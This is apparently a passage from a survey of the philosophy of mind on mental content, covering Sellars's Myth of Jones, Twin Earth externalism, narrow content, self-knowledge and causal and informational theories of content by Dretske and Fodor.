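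Sellars did not have to show that this ever happened. As *Wilfrid Sellars's "Rylean Myth" or "Myth of Jones" Argument* explains, he needed only a coherent alternative to the Cartesian account. We can put the argument like this:

1. On the Cartesian account, we can acquire the concept of a thought only through direct access to our own thoughts, and these are fundamentally unlike anything physical.
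2. Jones's community could acquire the concept by devising a theory to explain behaviour, and could then learn to report thoughts without inference.
3. So direct access is not the only possible source of the concept.
4. So our ability to report our thoughts directly does not show that they are a special kind of inner object.

Sellars argues mainly against transparency. He accepts that each of us has privileged access to our own thoughts, but denies that this access is invariable, infallible, or anything like perception. He also removes one motive for believing that thoughts are immaterial, without ruling out that they are. Jones's theory leaves open what thoughts are made of. They might belong to a separate substance, or they might turn out to be events in the cerebral cortex, just as chemists might identify an entity in their theory with one in physics.

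Critics have asked whether people could talk about meaning before they had a concept of thought. In *The Primacy of the Intentional*, Chisholm states the opposing principle that words get their reference from the thoughts they express. If understanding what it is for a word to refer requires the concept of thought, then the Ryleans already had the concept that Jones was supposed to introduce.

Sellars can agree with part of this. Ausonio Marras (1973), in *On Sellars' Linguistic Theory of Conceptual Activity*, explains that Sellars's claim concerned the order in which we conceive things, not which depends on which in reality. Molecules cause the pressure of a gas, even though people understood pressure before they had a theory of molecules. Similarly, thoughts can cause speech even if we first understand aboutness by talking about speech. This distinction meets the objection only if the Ryleans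 can understand meaning without mentioning thoughts. It also leaves open what gives thoughts their content, which Sellars explained by their role in reasoning and action.

A further difficulty is how training takes Dick from inferring his thoughts to reporting them directly. Triplett and deVries disagree about much of the story, but in an earlier commentary they both called this step "rather troublingly mysterious". Applause can train Dick to report his thoughts only if something in him already responds to them. A Cartesian may say that this response is direct awareness. But a reliable causal connection between the thought and the report would also be enough, and it wouldn't require Dick to inspect the thought. The story therefore weakens the inference from direct report to a special inner object, even though it doesn't explain how direct report works.

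Triplett's other objection applies more to sensations, which Jones introduces in a second theory. Triplett finds it baffling that people could burn their hands without understanding, from the feeling itself, why they pulled away. DeVries answers that the hand begins to move before the pain registers. Triplett grants this for reflexes, but points out that hunger builds gradually and still leads people to act. The objection has some force, but one could accept it for hunger and pain and still think Sellars was right about beliefs.

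### Fodor's argument for reduction

The Cartesian reply to the regress relied on items that represent by their own nature. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor argues that aboutness can't be a basic feature of the world. He expects that physicists will one day complete their list of the ultimate properties of things, and that it may include spin, charm and charge but won't include aboutness. He concludes, in a passage that Mendelovici and Bourget, in *Naturalizing intentionality*, quote in full, "If aboutness is real, it must really be something else." The argument is:

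1. Aboutness will not be on the physicists' final list of basic properties.
2. A real property that isn't on the list must be identical with, or at least supervene on, properties that are neither intentional nor semantic.
3. Aboutness is real.
4. So aboutness must be identical with, or supervene on, such properties.

This argument counts against the view that an idea's intrinsic content is a basic fact about it. It does not rule out every kind of intrinsic content, since aboutness might consist in a physical property internal to the brain. Fodor himself tried to explain aboutness through causal connections between inner representations and the things they represent.

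The conclusion is also weaker than the slogan because it allows for supervenience, which Fodor mentions only in a parenthesis, with a question mark. Aboutness could supervene on the physical even if nobody could say what it is in other terms, so a naturalistic theory of content might still be impossible.

The second premise is true only if everything real is on the list or depends on something that is. Mendelovici and Bourget argue that naturalism can't settle in advance whether this is so. They apply the point to consciousness first, because they are defending the view that intentionality comes from consciousness. If consciousness reduces to physical things, their theory is compatible with physicalism. If it doesn't, consciousness exists anyway, and the physicists' list was never complete. Either way, the list is not a reason to reject their theory.

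Scientists have revised their lists of basic properties before. Early seventeenth-century mechanists thought that only the impact of particles could move anything, so their list would have excluded electric charge. Physicists later added charge because they needed it to explain what they observed. Someone who takes aboutness to be basic could say that we need it to explain thought.

Fodor can answer that the cases differ. Charge affects how matter moves, and physicists found that effect. If aboutness were basic and had its own effect on what people do, some bodily movements would lack a complete physical cause. If it had no effect, what the woman's belief is about could not explain why she takes her umbrella. This answer is persuasive, but it relies on the premises of the causal argument, so Fodor's argument adds less to the case against the Cartesian than it first appears.

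One can also avoid the conclusion by denying the third premise. Eliminativists say there are no beliefs or desires. Dennett's position is less drastic, since he holds that a system has beliefs if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having them.

### Inner representations in a physical brain

These arguments make immateriality hard to defend and give us good reason not to treat ideas as objects that an inner observer inspects, but they don't show that the brain has no representations. The American philosopher Richard Rorty thought that anyone who accepted Sellars's story should give up mental representation. Jay Garfield, in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, replies that Rorty misunderstands what the story implies about introspection. Jones's theory explains behaviour by positing inner episodes with content, and Sellars thought the theory was essentially correct.

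Addis has an argument for inner content that a materialist can partly accept. Imagine two people who are alike except that one is thinking of mermaids and the other of unicorns. If we ask them what they are thinking about, they will give different answers. Mermaids and unicorns can't cause this difference, because they don't exist. So the two people themselves must differ, and a materialist can say that the difference is in their brains.

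Addis recognises that this does not show that the inner difference is a sign of anything, since a difference in blood sugar can also make two people behave differently without being about mermaids. But he concludes from the argument that any difference in what two people are thinking requires a difference in their non-relational properties. Hilary Putnam's Twin Earth thought experiment challenges this conclusion because it describes two people who are alike on the inside but think about different things.

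## Is what we think fixed by what is inside the head?

Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, describes an imaginary planet called Twin Earth, which is almost exactly like ours. Some of its people even speak English. But the liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain is a different compound from H2O, with a long formula that Putnam shortens to XYZ. XYZ tastes like water and quenches thirst, and nobody could tell the two liquids apart in ordinary conditions.

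Suppose it is 1750, and chemists on both planets have yet to discover what these liquids are made of. Oscar, an ordinary man on Earth, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and the same words going through his head. Both men call the local liquid "water". Putnam argues as follows:

1. Oscar's word "water" applies to H2O and not to XYZ.
2. Twin Oscar's word "water" applies to XYZ and not to H2O.
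3. The two men are in the same psychological state, if we leave their surroundings out of account.
4. So a speaker's psychological state, in this sense, does not settle what his words apply to.

One might object that in 1750 "water" applied to any liquid that looked and tasted right, and that chemists narrowed its meaning later. Putnam replies that when people point to a glass and say "this is water", they mean to pick out whatever is the same liquid as the stuff they usually call water. Finding out whether two samples are the same liquid may take a great deal of research. Someone who called XYZ "water" in 1750 was therefore making a mistake, although nobody could yet have corrected it.

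The example is flawed because human bodies are mostly water, so Twin Oscar can't be an exact duplicate. Putnam has other examples that avoid this problem. In one, he says that he can't tell an elm from a beech and has exactly the same concept of both. Yet when he says "elm" he means elms. If people on Twin Earth had swapped the two words, his duplicate would mean beeches by "elm". Putnam concludes that "'meanings' just ain't in the head".

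This conclusion is about words, but Colin McGinn and Tyler Burge soon extended it to thoughts. Oscar believes that water is wet. Twin Oscar has never seen or heard of water, so he has no beliefs about it. He believes instead that XYZ is wet, though he wouldn't put it that way. Externalism, the view that content depends partly on the thinker's surroundings, contradicts the Cartesian claim of independence. Internalists hold that content depends only on the thinker.

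Putnam thought it absurd to suppose that his duplicate's psychological state differed from his own. Burge disagrees. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Foundations of Mind*, he holds that the twins' thoughts differ, as well as the liquids outside them. Donald Davidson used sunburn to show how this is possible. A sunburn is on the skin, but it is a sunburn only because the sun caused it, and a lamp could have produced exactly the same redness.

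An internalist could treat "water" like the word "here". Two people in different cities who think "it is raining here" are thinking about different places, but in a sense they have the same thought. Putnam once held that "water" has a hidden element that works this way. But if Oscar flew to Twin Earth, "here" would immediately refer to his new location, whereas he would still mean H2O by "water" and would be wrong to call the liquid in the lakes there "water". Burge rejected the comparison, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge (1946—)* reports that Putnam later gave it up.

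### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, gives a three-step example in which the physical surroundings stay the same and only other people's use of a word changes. In the first step, a man has had arthritis for years and has many true beliefs about it, such as that having arthritis is better than having cancer of the liver. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts this and asks what else might be wrong.

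Next, imagine that everything in the man's body and experience is the same from his birth until he speaks to the doctor. He has the same aches and hears the same words at the same times. But in the imagined community, doctors and dictionaries also use "arthritis" for other rheumatoid ailments, including the one in his thigh.

Finally, Burge argues that in this second situation the man can't believe he has arthritis in his thigh, because neither he nor anyone he has learned from uses "arthritis" to mean arthritis. His belief is about a broader class of ailments, and it may well be true. In the first situation his belief was false, although nothing inside him was different.

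Twin Earth depends on water having a hidden chemical nature. The arthritis case doesn't depend on a hidden nature, so Burge can make the same argument about sofas and contracts. The argument also applies to real people. British and American speakers use "chicory" and "endive" the opposite way round, and most people can't tell the two salad leaves apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) points out that a Briton and an American could be alike in every relevant internal respect and still think about different plants when each says that chicory is delicious.

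Gabriel Segal, an internalist, replies that a man who thinks arthritis can occur in the thigh doesn't have the concept of arthritis. The man has his own concept, which covers the ailment in his thigh, and uses the wrong word for it. But the man gives up his belief when the doctor corrects him, which counts against Segal's reply. If Segal were right, the belief would have been true all along, and the man should answer that he still has the disease he meant, whatever doctors call it. He seems instead to have been trying to think about the same disease as everyone else.

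Segal's reply to Putnam is stronger. Some concepts that people meant to apply to a natural kind, such as the concept of phlogiston, turned out to apply to nothing. Chemists still reasoned with the concept of phlogiston, and it helps explain the experiments they did. So people can reason with a concept even if no real substance gives it content. Segal suspects the same is true of our concept of water, since we would reason and act the same way whether or not the substance existed. But this shows only that some concepts don't require a sample of the thing they are about. Someone who had a sample might still have a thought that depended on it.

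### Shadows and cracks

In two papers published in 1986, Burge argued that how things look to us, and which shapes and surfaces our experiences represent, also depend on what the world is like. A Cartesian might accept this dependence for thoughts about water and arthritis but insist that perception could stay the same however much the world varied.

Suppose a woman often sees tiny shadows on smooth surfaces. Occasionally, a crack of the same size affects her eyes in the same way, and she mistakes it for a shadow. Now suppose the laws of optics were different, so that there were no such shadows and only cracks affected her eyes in this way, but her body had the same physical history. Burge argues that she would then see the cracks as cracks, so the same state of her visual system that misrepresents a crack in the first world would be accurate in the second.

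A premise of the argument is that what a kind of perceptual state represents depends on what normally produces it. Burge found support for this in the work of the vision scientist David Marr, who explained how the visual system could recover the shapes of objects from the light on the retina. Many different scenes could produce the same pattern of light, so the process works only where certain general facts hold, such as that surfaces are mostly smooth. Burge concluded that Marr's theory identifies perceptual states partly by the environment in which they normally occur.

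Critics read Marr differently. Frances Egan examines Burge's claim in *Individualism, Computation, and Perceptual Content*, and holds that the computations in Marr's theory would be the same in any environment. Segal argued that the theory would assign the woman's state the same content in both worlds, covering both shadows and cracks, since nothing she does depends on the difference. If Segal is right, she is not making an error in either world, because her state represents only that there is a thin dark mark of either kind. This avoids the conclusion, but it makes perception less specific, and one could remove almost any perceptual error by broadening the content in this way.

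Burge later argued more generally that perception cannot represent the physical environment without some causal relations between perceivers and the environment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as his strongest ground for externalism, since our concepts of water and sofas ultimately depend on perception. On this argument, a demon could have begun deceiving people yesterday, but its victims could not have the same perceptions as us if no one had ever had contact with a physical world.

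### Narrow content

Methodological solipsism is Putnam's name for the assumption that no psychological state, properly speaking, requires anything to exist besides the person who is in it. He found it "pretty explicit in Descartes". Ordinary jealousy doesn't meet this standard, because being jealous of a rival requires the rival to exist. A psychologist who accepted the assumption would have to redefine jealousy so that people could be jealous of their own hallucinations.

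Putnam introduced the term to criticise the assumption, but in 1980 Fodor adopted the assumption as a working rule for psychology. He held that thinking is a kind of computation, and that computational processes respond only to the form of inner representations, as the circuits of an adding machine respond only to voltages. If Oscar and Twin Oscar have inner representations with the same form, the same processes will take place in both.

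Fodor also argued that if psychologists had to study the relation between thinkers and the things they think about, they would need a scientific description of those things, and would have to wait for chemists and all other scientists to finish their work. This argument is less persuasive, because vision scientists have learned a lot about how people see surfaces without waiting for a complete physics of surfaces.

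Most defenders of this approach accept that the ordinary content of thoughts is wide, but add a second kind of content that the twins share. The obvious candidate for the narrow content of "water" is a description, such as "the clear, odourless liquid that falls from the sky and fills the lakes around here". But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* points out that "liquid" and "lake" may have wide content themselves. If we replace them with further descriptions, the same problem may arise.

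Stephen White in 1982 and Fodor in 1987 proposed instead that narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. A function here is a rule that gives one output for each input. The input is the environment in which someone acquired a concept, and the output is what the concept is about:

- Earth → H2O
- Twin Earth → XYZ

Oscar and Twin Oscar share the whole rule, but they think about different liquids because they grew up in different places. Suppose each looks at a glass and has the thought he would express by saying "that glass contains water". The table shows when each man's thought is true.

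| Where the thinker acquired "water" | Glass of H2O | Glass of XYZ | Glass of sulphuric acid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | True | False | False |
| Twin Earth | False | True | False |

Each row gives a wide content, and the narrow content is the rule that takes us from a place to a row. Fodor himself recognised two difficulties with this. The first is that we can't say what the narrow content of a thought is. To say it, we would need a sentence with that content, but the English sentence "that glass contains water" has the wide content in the first row, and a sentence of Twin English has the wide content in the second.

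The other difficulty is that narrow content may not be content at all, because it doesn't determine what would make a thought true. If we know only that someone has a thought with the narrow content in the table, and that the glass contains XYZ, we can't tell whether the thought is true. We also have to know where the thinker comes from.

We can give the thought truth conditions by evaluating it only in the world where the thinker has it and acquired the concept. Roughly, it is then true if the glass contains whatever liquid his "water" thoughts come from. So it is true for Oscar if his glass contains H2O, true for Twin Oscar if his contains XYZ, and false for either if the glass contains acid. Philosophers call these truth conditions a diagonal proposition because they correspond to the diagonal entries in a larger version of the table.

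Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker object that we need to know which possible thinkers count as having the same thought. If having the same inner symbol is enough, we must include someone whose symbol means that dogs have fur. If they need the same wide content, Twin Oscar no longer counts. If they need the same narrow content, we have explained narrow content in terms of itself. David Chalmers avoids this problem by asking which possibilities a thinker should accept as fitting her thought if they turned out to be actual, whether or not they contain a thinker with that thought. For example, if you found out that the stuff in our lakes has always been XYZ, you would conclude that water is XYZ, not that the lakes contain no water.

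Saul Kripke's example of Pierre suggests why something like narrow content would be useful, even if it is hard to define. Pierre grows up in France believing that London is pretty, which he expresses as "Londres est jolie". He later moves to an unattractive part of London, learns English from his neighbours and comes to believe that London is not pretty, without realising that it is the city he calls "Londres". His beliefs contradict each other in their wide content, but he has made no mistake in reasoning. On the two-factor view, which Block defended in 1986, beliefs also have a narrow factor, their functional role, and Pierre's two beliefs have different functional roles. Block left it open whether functional role is a kind of content or only helps to determine content. Stalnaker agrees that we need to describe the world as Pierre sees it, but he doubts that such a description has to be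 narrow, because people's view of the world depends on their surroundings as much as the meanings of their words do. By the mid-1990s Fodor had also stopped thinking that narrow content was important for psychology.

### Do we know what we are thinking?

Descartes thought he could know what he was thinking while doubting that there was an external world. This is puzzling if the content of a thought depends on that world. Burge sharpened the problem in 1988 with a thought experiment called slow switching. Suppose someone moves Oscar to Twin Earth in his sleep, and he doesn't notice. At first he still means H2O by "water". But after years of drinking XYZ and talking about it with his neighbours, he comes to mean XYZ, though nothing seems to him to have changed. If he can't tell by reflection whether he is having a water thought or a twin-water thought, how can he know what he is thinking?

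Burge's answer starts from Descartes's example, "I am thinking", and extends it to judgements such as "I am thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet". Oscar can't make this judgement without thinking that water is wet, so the judgement makes itself true. It also takes its content from the thought it reports, so both are about H2O on Earth and about XYZ after a slow switch. Oscar therefore can't have one of these thoughts and report the other.

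*Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) explains Burge's comparison of self-knowledge with perception. You can know by looking that there is a barn in front of you without first checking that the area isn't full of painted barn fronts. Burge argues that Oscar can likewise know what he is thinking without knowing the conditions that make his thought possible. Descartes could think about his thoughts without thinking about physical objects, and he mistakenly inferred from this that the nature of his thoughts did not depend on such objects.

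This answer works for the judgements it covers, but it covers few. As Paul Boghossian pointed out in 1989, you can judge that you believe in free trade, or that you are afraid of flying, and be wrong, because judging doesn't produce the belief or the fear. Nor does judging that you had a certain thought yesterday make it true that you had it. Boghossian adds that if Oscar later learns that people have been switching him, he may be unable to say what he was thinking on a given day. If he has forgotten nothing, it looks as though he didn't know at the time. Burge answers that memory can preserve the original content. Others say that Oscar's memories come to be about XYZ too, so he loses knowledge without forgetting anything in the ordinary sense.

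On Burge's account, Oscar also can't compare his thoughts. Suppose Oscar remembers swimming in water as a child on Earth, and his memory still has its old content. He now sees a glass of XYZ, thinks "that is water", and infers that he once swam in the same kind of liquid. He has confused two concepts, and no amount of reflection would reveal the mistake. Boghossian thinks self-knowledge is of little use if it doesn't protect us from simple errors like this. Burge can reply that Oscar's situation is very unusual, although something similar could happen to an American who moves to London and gradually picks up the British use of "chicory".

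Michael McKinsey argued in 1991 that externalists who accept self-knowledge face the opposite problem, because they can know too much. If Oscar can know by reflection that he is thinking about water, and can know by philosophical argument that only people in a world with water can think about it, he can deduce that water exists without looking. The best reply is that the second premise is too strong. Burge allows that someone in a world without water could acquire the concept from other people, or by working out that a compound of hydrogen and oxygen was possible. One could amend the premise to say that either water or a community with the concept must exist, but Oscar shouldn't be able to know that by reflection any more than he can know that water exists. Externalists can still deny that philosophical argument alone rules out every other way to acquire the concept.

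Transparency therefore holds only in a weaker form. Oscar can know that he is thinking that water is wet, but he can't always tell by reflection whether he thought the same thing last year.

### How can distant facts move an arm?

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces a problem about causation with the example of a soda machine that gives you a soda if you put in a good enough counterfeit dollar. The machine responds to the size and markings of the paper, not to where it was printed. Wide content seems to be like the note's origin. What Oscar thinks depends partly on things outside him, such as lakes, dictionaries and past events, but activity in his nerves moves his arm when he reaches for a glass.

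Fodor turned this into an argument for narrow content in 1987:

1. Mental states cause behaviour because of their content.
2. What a state has the power to cause depends only on its intrinsic properties.
3. Wide content is not intrinsic, since the twins differ in it.
4. So mental states must also have narrow content, which the twins share.

Fodor defends the second premise against the objection that Oscar's thoughts lead him to fetch water while Twin Oscar's lead him to fetch XYZ. He replies that we should compare causal powers in the same surroundings. An astronaut on the Moon can lift a weight that you can't lift on Earth, but this doesn't make her stronger than you. If Twin Oscar were standing in Oscar's kitchen, he would turn on the same tap and get water.

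Burge objects that we often identify things by what they do in their normal environment. A heart and an organ for pumping waste might be so alike that a surgeon could use one in place of the other, but biologists would still have good reason to distinguish them. He adds that causes can act locally even if we classify them by their relations to distant things. Fodor conceded in 1991 that some relational properties matter to what a thing can cause. Being a planet is one, although it depends on having a star to orbit. But he argued that being about water is not one of them, because the difference it makes is merely verbal. Of course a thought about water leads to an action we describe as reaching for water, just as a thought about XYZ leads to one we describe as reaching for XYZ.

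Fred Dretske gave a different answer in his 1988 book *Explaining Behavior*. He distinguished what triggers an event from what set things up so that the trigger would have that effect. In the soda machine, the paper's size and markings trigger the release of the can. But engineers built the machine to respond to those markings because genuine dollars have them, so facts about genuine dollars help explain why the machine works as it does.

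Learning can set up a brain in a similar way, without an engineer. Suppose a young jay eats a poisonous monarch butterfly and gets sick. Afterwards, a brain state that detects monarchs makes the jay turn away from them. The state's electrical properties explain how it moves the bird's muscles. But it came to control this movement because it indicated that monarchs were present, and monarchs had made the bird sick, so on Dretske's account the state's content explains why it gained that control. Relations to distant things can therefore help explain the movement through the bird's past, without acting on its muscles from a distance.

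One might object that content still makes no difference to what the jay does now, because once the connection exists, the brain state would move the jay's muscles in the same way whatever it had once indicated. Dretske replies by distinguishing a movement from behaviour, which is the whole process of an inner state's causing a movement. Neurons explain the movement, while content explains why this process takes place in the bird at all. The distinction is reasonable and allows both explanations to be true, but it fits habits better than new beliefs. If you hear that a bridge is closed and turn your car round, that belief has had no time to acquire control of anything, so Dretske has to rely on the history of the concepts in it.

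His answer also assumes that the jay's brain state is about monarchs. Viceroy butterflies look much like monarchs and cause the same state, so he still has to explain why the state represents monarchs rather than monarchs-or-viceroys.

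## Can causes and information give a thought its content?

A photograph of Judy may look just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Perhaps a brain state is about monarch butterflies, or horses, for the same sort of reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, the photograph example comes from Dennis Stampe, whose 1977 paper did much to start the current interest in causal theories.

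Philosophers often write HORSE in capitals for the vehicle, the inner state we normally use to think about horses. On what Fodor called the crude causal theory, a state represents whatever reliably causes it. Horses cause HORSE, so HORSE represents horses. Nobody holds this theory, but its main fault reappears in more careful ones.

Suppose a woman walking home on a dark night sees a cow in a field and takes it for a horse. Mendelovici and Bourget use a case like this to show what goes wrong:

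1. A state represents whatever reliably causes it.
2. Horses reliably cause HORSE, and so do cows on dark nights.
3. So HORSE represents horses-or-cows-on-dark-nights.
4. The animal in the field is a cow on a dark night.
5. So the woman has represented it correctly.

On this theory, error is impossible, because whatever reliably causes a state is part of what that state represents. Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because the theory replaces the content *horse* with the disjunction *horse or cow on a dark night*. We can't solve it by ruling out disjunctive contents, since someone might have a single concept that covers mice and rats.

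We also can't solve the problem by saying that cows cause HORSE too rarely to count as reliable causes. In *Covariance II*, a chapter of his 1989 book on mental representation, Robert Cummins points out that we can always describe the circumstances in more detail, so that this cow, at this distance and in this light, would cause HORSE every time. And people make some mistakes regularly, such as taking shrews for mice.

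A mental state can be caused by something it isn't about, even when nobody makes a mistake. Thinking about jockeys may lead you to think about horses, but HORSE doesn't mean *horse or thought about jockeys*. Boghossian's *Naturalizing Content* treats such cases as part of the same problem. A causal theory has to pick out the causes that determine content, and do so without mentioning content.

### Dretske's theory of information

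In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), Dretske tried to explain a thought's content in terms of information. Communication engineers measure how much information a channel carries on average, but Dretske wanted to know what information a particular signal carries. The ringing of your phone carries the information that someone has dialled your number. It doesn't carry the information that your neighbour's phone is ringing, even if it is, because no law connects the two.

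Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, gives the definition. A signal *r* carries the information that *C* if and only if

P(*C* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*C* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. In other words, the signal makes *C* certain, and *C* was not certain without it. We work out the probability with certain background conditions fixed. A voltmeter's spring could break, but we ignore this possibility when we ask what the reading tells us about the voltage.

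Dretske had several reasons for requiring a probability of 1. If 0.9 were enough, a signal could carry the information that an animal is a horse and the information that it is brown, but not the information that it is a brown horse, because each might be 0.91 probable while the combination was only 0.82 probable. Information could also be lost along a chain of signals. If each signal made the one before it 0.91 probable, two steps could reduce the probability to about 0.83. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, still thought the requirement was a mistake, though not one fatal to Dretske's general plan.

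Now suppose that horses cause 95 of every 100 occurrences of HORSE, cows at night cause the other 5, and these proportions match the real probabilities.

| What is in front of the person | Probability given HORSE |
|---|---|
| A horse | 0.95 |
| A cow at night | 0.05 |
| A horse or a cow at night | 1 |

By Dretske's definition, HORSE carries only the information that there is a horse or a cow at night. Lowering the probability threshold to 0.9 would let it also carry the information that there is a horse. But a disjunction is never less probable than either of its parts, so at any threshold where HORSE carries the information *horse*, it also carries *horse or cow at night*.

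Dretske recognised that information alone could not be the content of belief. On his definition, a state can carry the information that there is a horse only if there is one. He therefore had to explain how a state could mean *horse* even when it does not carry that information.

### Learning what a bird is

Dretske's solution compares brain states to the ink on a map. A patch of blue ink means water because mapmakers use blue ink to carry information about water. It still means water if a careless mapmaker puts a lake in the wrong place. Dretske thought that learning could give brain states meaning in a similar way, by giving them the function of carrying information.

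Suppose a teacher shows a child birds and other animals, and corrects her until she can pick out the birds. A state in the child's brain now responds to the information that a thing is a bird, and Dretske holds that this determines what the state represents. If she later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", she has a false belief. Similarly, HORSE would mean *horse* because only horses caused it while she was learning, and she would be making a mistake if a cow caused it afterwards.

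Learning can also separate contents that always occur together. Since all water contains oxygen, any signal that carries the information that something is water also carries the information that it contains oxygen. But once a child has learned to recognise water, we can show her rust, which also contains oxygen. If she doesn't respond to the rust as she does to water, she has learned about water and not about oxygen.

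Fodor (1984), in *Semantics, Wisconsin style*, objected that learning has no principled stopping point. Children use a word correctly, then incorrectly, then correctly again, and adults continue to refine their concepts. His more serious objection is that a cow at night would have caused HORSE during the child's lessons about horses if she had met one. So we could equally say that she learned to respond to horses-or-cows-at-night, and that her lessons happened to include only horses.

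If the content of the child's thought depends on how the teacher would have corrected her, it depends on what the teacher meant her to learn, and the teacher's intentions already have content. An animal can sometimes learn from a mistake without a teacher, as when a jay eats a monarch butterfly and gets sick, but only if the mistake has consequences. Cummins adds that Dretske's account leaves out innate representations, and that people rarely learn to identify anything perfectly. Dretske later turned to functions for a better answer.

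Stampe had appealed to normal conditions instead of a learning period. HORSE would represent whatever causes it in good light, at close range and with nothing in the way. This excludes cows seen at night, but thinking about jockeys can cause HORSE even in good light. A defender of the theory must also specify which conditions are normal without describing them as those in which people recognise horses correctly.

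### Asymmetric dependence

Fodor developed a different solution in 1987 and 1990. He noticed that cows at night cause HORSE only because horses do. The woman thinks of a horse because the cow looks like one. But horses would cause HORSE even if no cow ever did. On his theory, HORSE means *horse* if three conditions hold:

1. It is a law that horses cause HORSE.
2. If anything else causes HORSE, its doing so depends on horses causing HORSE, but horses causing HORSE does not depend on it.
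3. This dependence holds at the time in question, and is not only a matter of how the connections arose.

The laws can have exceptions, as the laws of geology do. We can test the dependence by imagining that we break each connection in turn:

- **Break the horse link:** if horses no longer caused HORSE, looking like a horse would no longer make the woman think of horses. So the cow wouldn't cause HORSE either.
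- **Break the cow link:** if she carried a torch and learned to recognise cows by it, they would stop causing HORSE. Horses would still cause it.

The cow link therefore depends on the horse link, and not the other way round, so HORSE means *horse* and the woman has made a mistake. The theory gives the same result for thoughts about jockeys, which lead to HORSE only because HORSE is already connected with horses. This is an advantage over the appeal to normal conditions, because Fodor can allow many things to cause HORSE when nothing has gone wrong.

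The third condition excludes cases such as Pavlov's dogs. A bell makes a dog salivate only because food did so first, but salivation does not mean *food*. This dependence is only historical, because once the dog has learned to respond to the bell, the bell might still make it salivate even if food no longer did.

### Is the dependence really asymmetric?

Cummins doubts that breaking the links gives such a clear result. He discusses mice and shrews, but his argument applies equally to horses and cows. Horses cause HORSE by looking horsey, and so do cows at night. So we can break the links in several places.

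| What changes | Do horses cause HORSE? | Do cows at night cause HORSE? |
|---|---|---|
| The horsey look stops causing HORSE | No | No |
| Horses stop looking horsey | No | Yes |
| Cows at night stop looking horsey | Yes | No |

Fodor gets the result he wants if we use the first row to break the horse link and the third row to break the cow link. But if a disease disfigured all the horses, as in the second row, cows at night would still cause HORSE. Cummins admits that he has no decisive argument against choosing the rows in this way, but he objects that such a contrived rule no longer explains why HORSE means *horse*.

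Putnam, in *A Theory of Reference*, raises a similar problem about the word "soldier". Soldiers cause people to say "soldier", and so do people who pretend to be soldiers. Fodor needs soldiers to still cause people to use the word even if pretenders didn't. Pretenders might not cause it if people could always spot them, but this would require extraordinary abilities. It seems more likely that the word would have changed its meaning, in which case real soldiers wouldn't cause people to use it either, and each causal connection would depend on the other.

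Critics have also asked why the dependence should hold at all. HORSE is presumably a pattern of brain activity, and many things might produce it. If cows at night produce it only because horses do, the obvious explanation is that HORSE means *horse* and the woman mistakes the cow for a horse. But Fodor can't give this explanation, because he is using the dependence to explain why HORSE means *horse*.

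He could instead say, without mentioning meaning, that cows produce HORSE by looking like horses. This explains why both links depend on the horsey look. But the disfigured horses show that it doesn't explain why the cow link depends on the horse link.

The theory also seems to presuppose a normally working perceiver. In a 1994 objection described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa argued that a surgeon might produce HORSE with an electrode, and could still do so if horses stopped causing it. This would violate the second condition, and since surgeons might be able to produce almost any brain state this way, hardly any state would satisfy Fodor's theory. We could count only causes that act through a normally working perceptual system, but then we would need to say what makes it normal. If it is normal because it represents things correctly, the account is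 circular.

Cummins finds a similar circle in how people detect things. A proton can cause a physicist to think about protons only because she understands her instruments, and understanding them requires many other representations. Fodor answers that the connection between protons and PROTON is enough to give PROTON its content, however the connection comes about. We can identify the mechanism behind the connection by what it does, without mentioning the physicist's knowledge. This may avoid a circular definition, but Cummins objects that a mechanism that uses representations does little to explain how representation is possible.

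### Hidden substances and missing unicorns

Boghossian tests Fodor's theory with a variation on Twin Earth in which a liquid, ABC, differs from water only in ways that would show up inside a black hole, where nobody could survive to observe them. In any situation people could reach, ABC would cause WATER if H2O did. Since neither causal link can break without the other, the theory can't make WATER mean H2O alone. Yet ABC seems to be a different substance, which people would mistake for water. Boghossian concludes that Fodor's theory wrongly limits what we can think about to differences we could detect.

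Fodor responded by adding that HORSE can mean *horse* only if horses have actually caused some occurrences of it. If ABC exists only on Pluto, it has never caused anyone to think of water, so WATER doesn't represent it. But Boghossian imagines traces of ABC in our lakes and rivers. ABC would then have caused some WATER thoughts, although it still seems to be an impurity in the water, like fool's gold among samples of gold.

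Jesse Prinz also combines a lawful connection with actual history. He requires horses to be the "incipient cause" of HORSE, meaning roughly that they played a part in originally forming it (Artiga 2012). If the woman formed HORSE by meeting horses in daylight, this requirement excludes the cow she meets later. It also excludes the ABC if it was not in the samples from which she formed WATER. But light and retinal activity were also present when she formed HORSE, so we still have to explain why HORSE isn't about them.

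Appealing to actual history also makes it harder to explain thoughts about things that don't exist, since no unicorn has ever caused UNICORN. Without the historical condition, Fodor could say that unicorns would cause UNICORN if there were any, and that a horse with a false horn causes it only because real unicorns would. If he adds the condition, UNICORN must be a combination of simpler representations. Boghossian sees no reason why every concept of something non-existent should be complex.

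Even the original theory works badly for some things that do not exist. The laws in Fodor's theory connect kinds or properties, but Vulcan, a planet that nineteenth-century astronomers wrongly believed in, would have been an individual. Putnam argues that witches are difficult too, because if a witch must have magical powers, we cannot learn from any natural science what witches would cause people to think.

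Thoughts about real things that are out of sight are easier for a causal theory to explain. Someone in an empty room can think about horses because a question reminds her of them, and Fodor can say that the question causes the thought HORSE only because horses do. Thoughts about numbers are harder to explain, since the number seven doesn't cause anything. Causal theorists usually reply that their conditions are sufficient for content but not necessary. This protects the theory from counterexamples, but they still need another account of thoughts about numbers.

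### The horse or the pattern on the retina?

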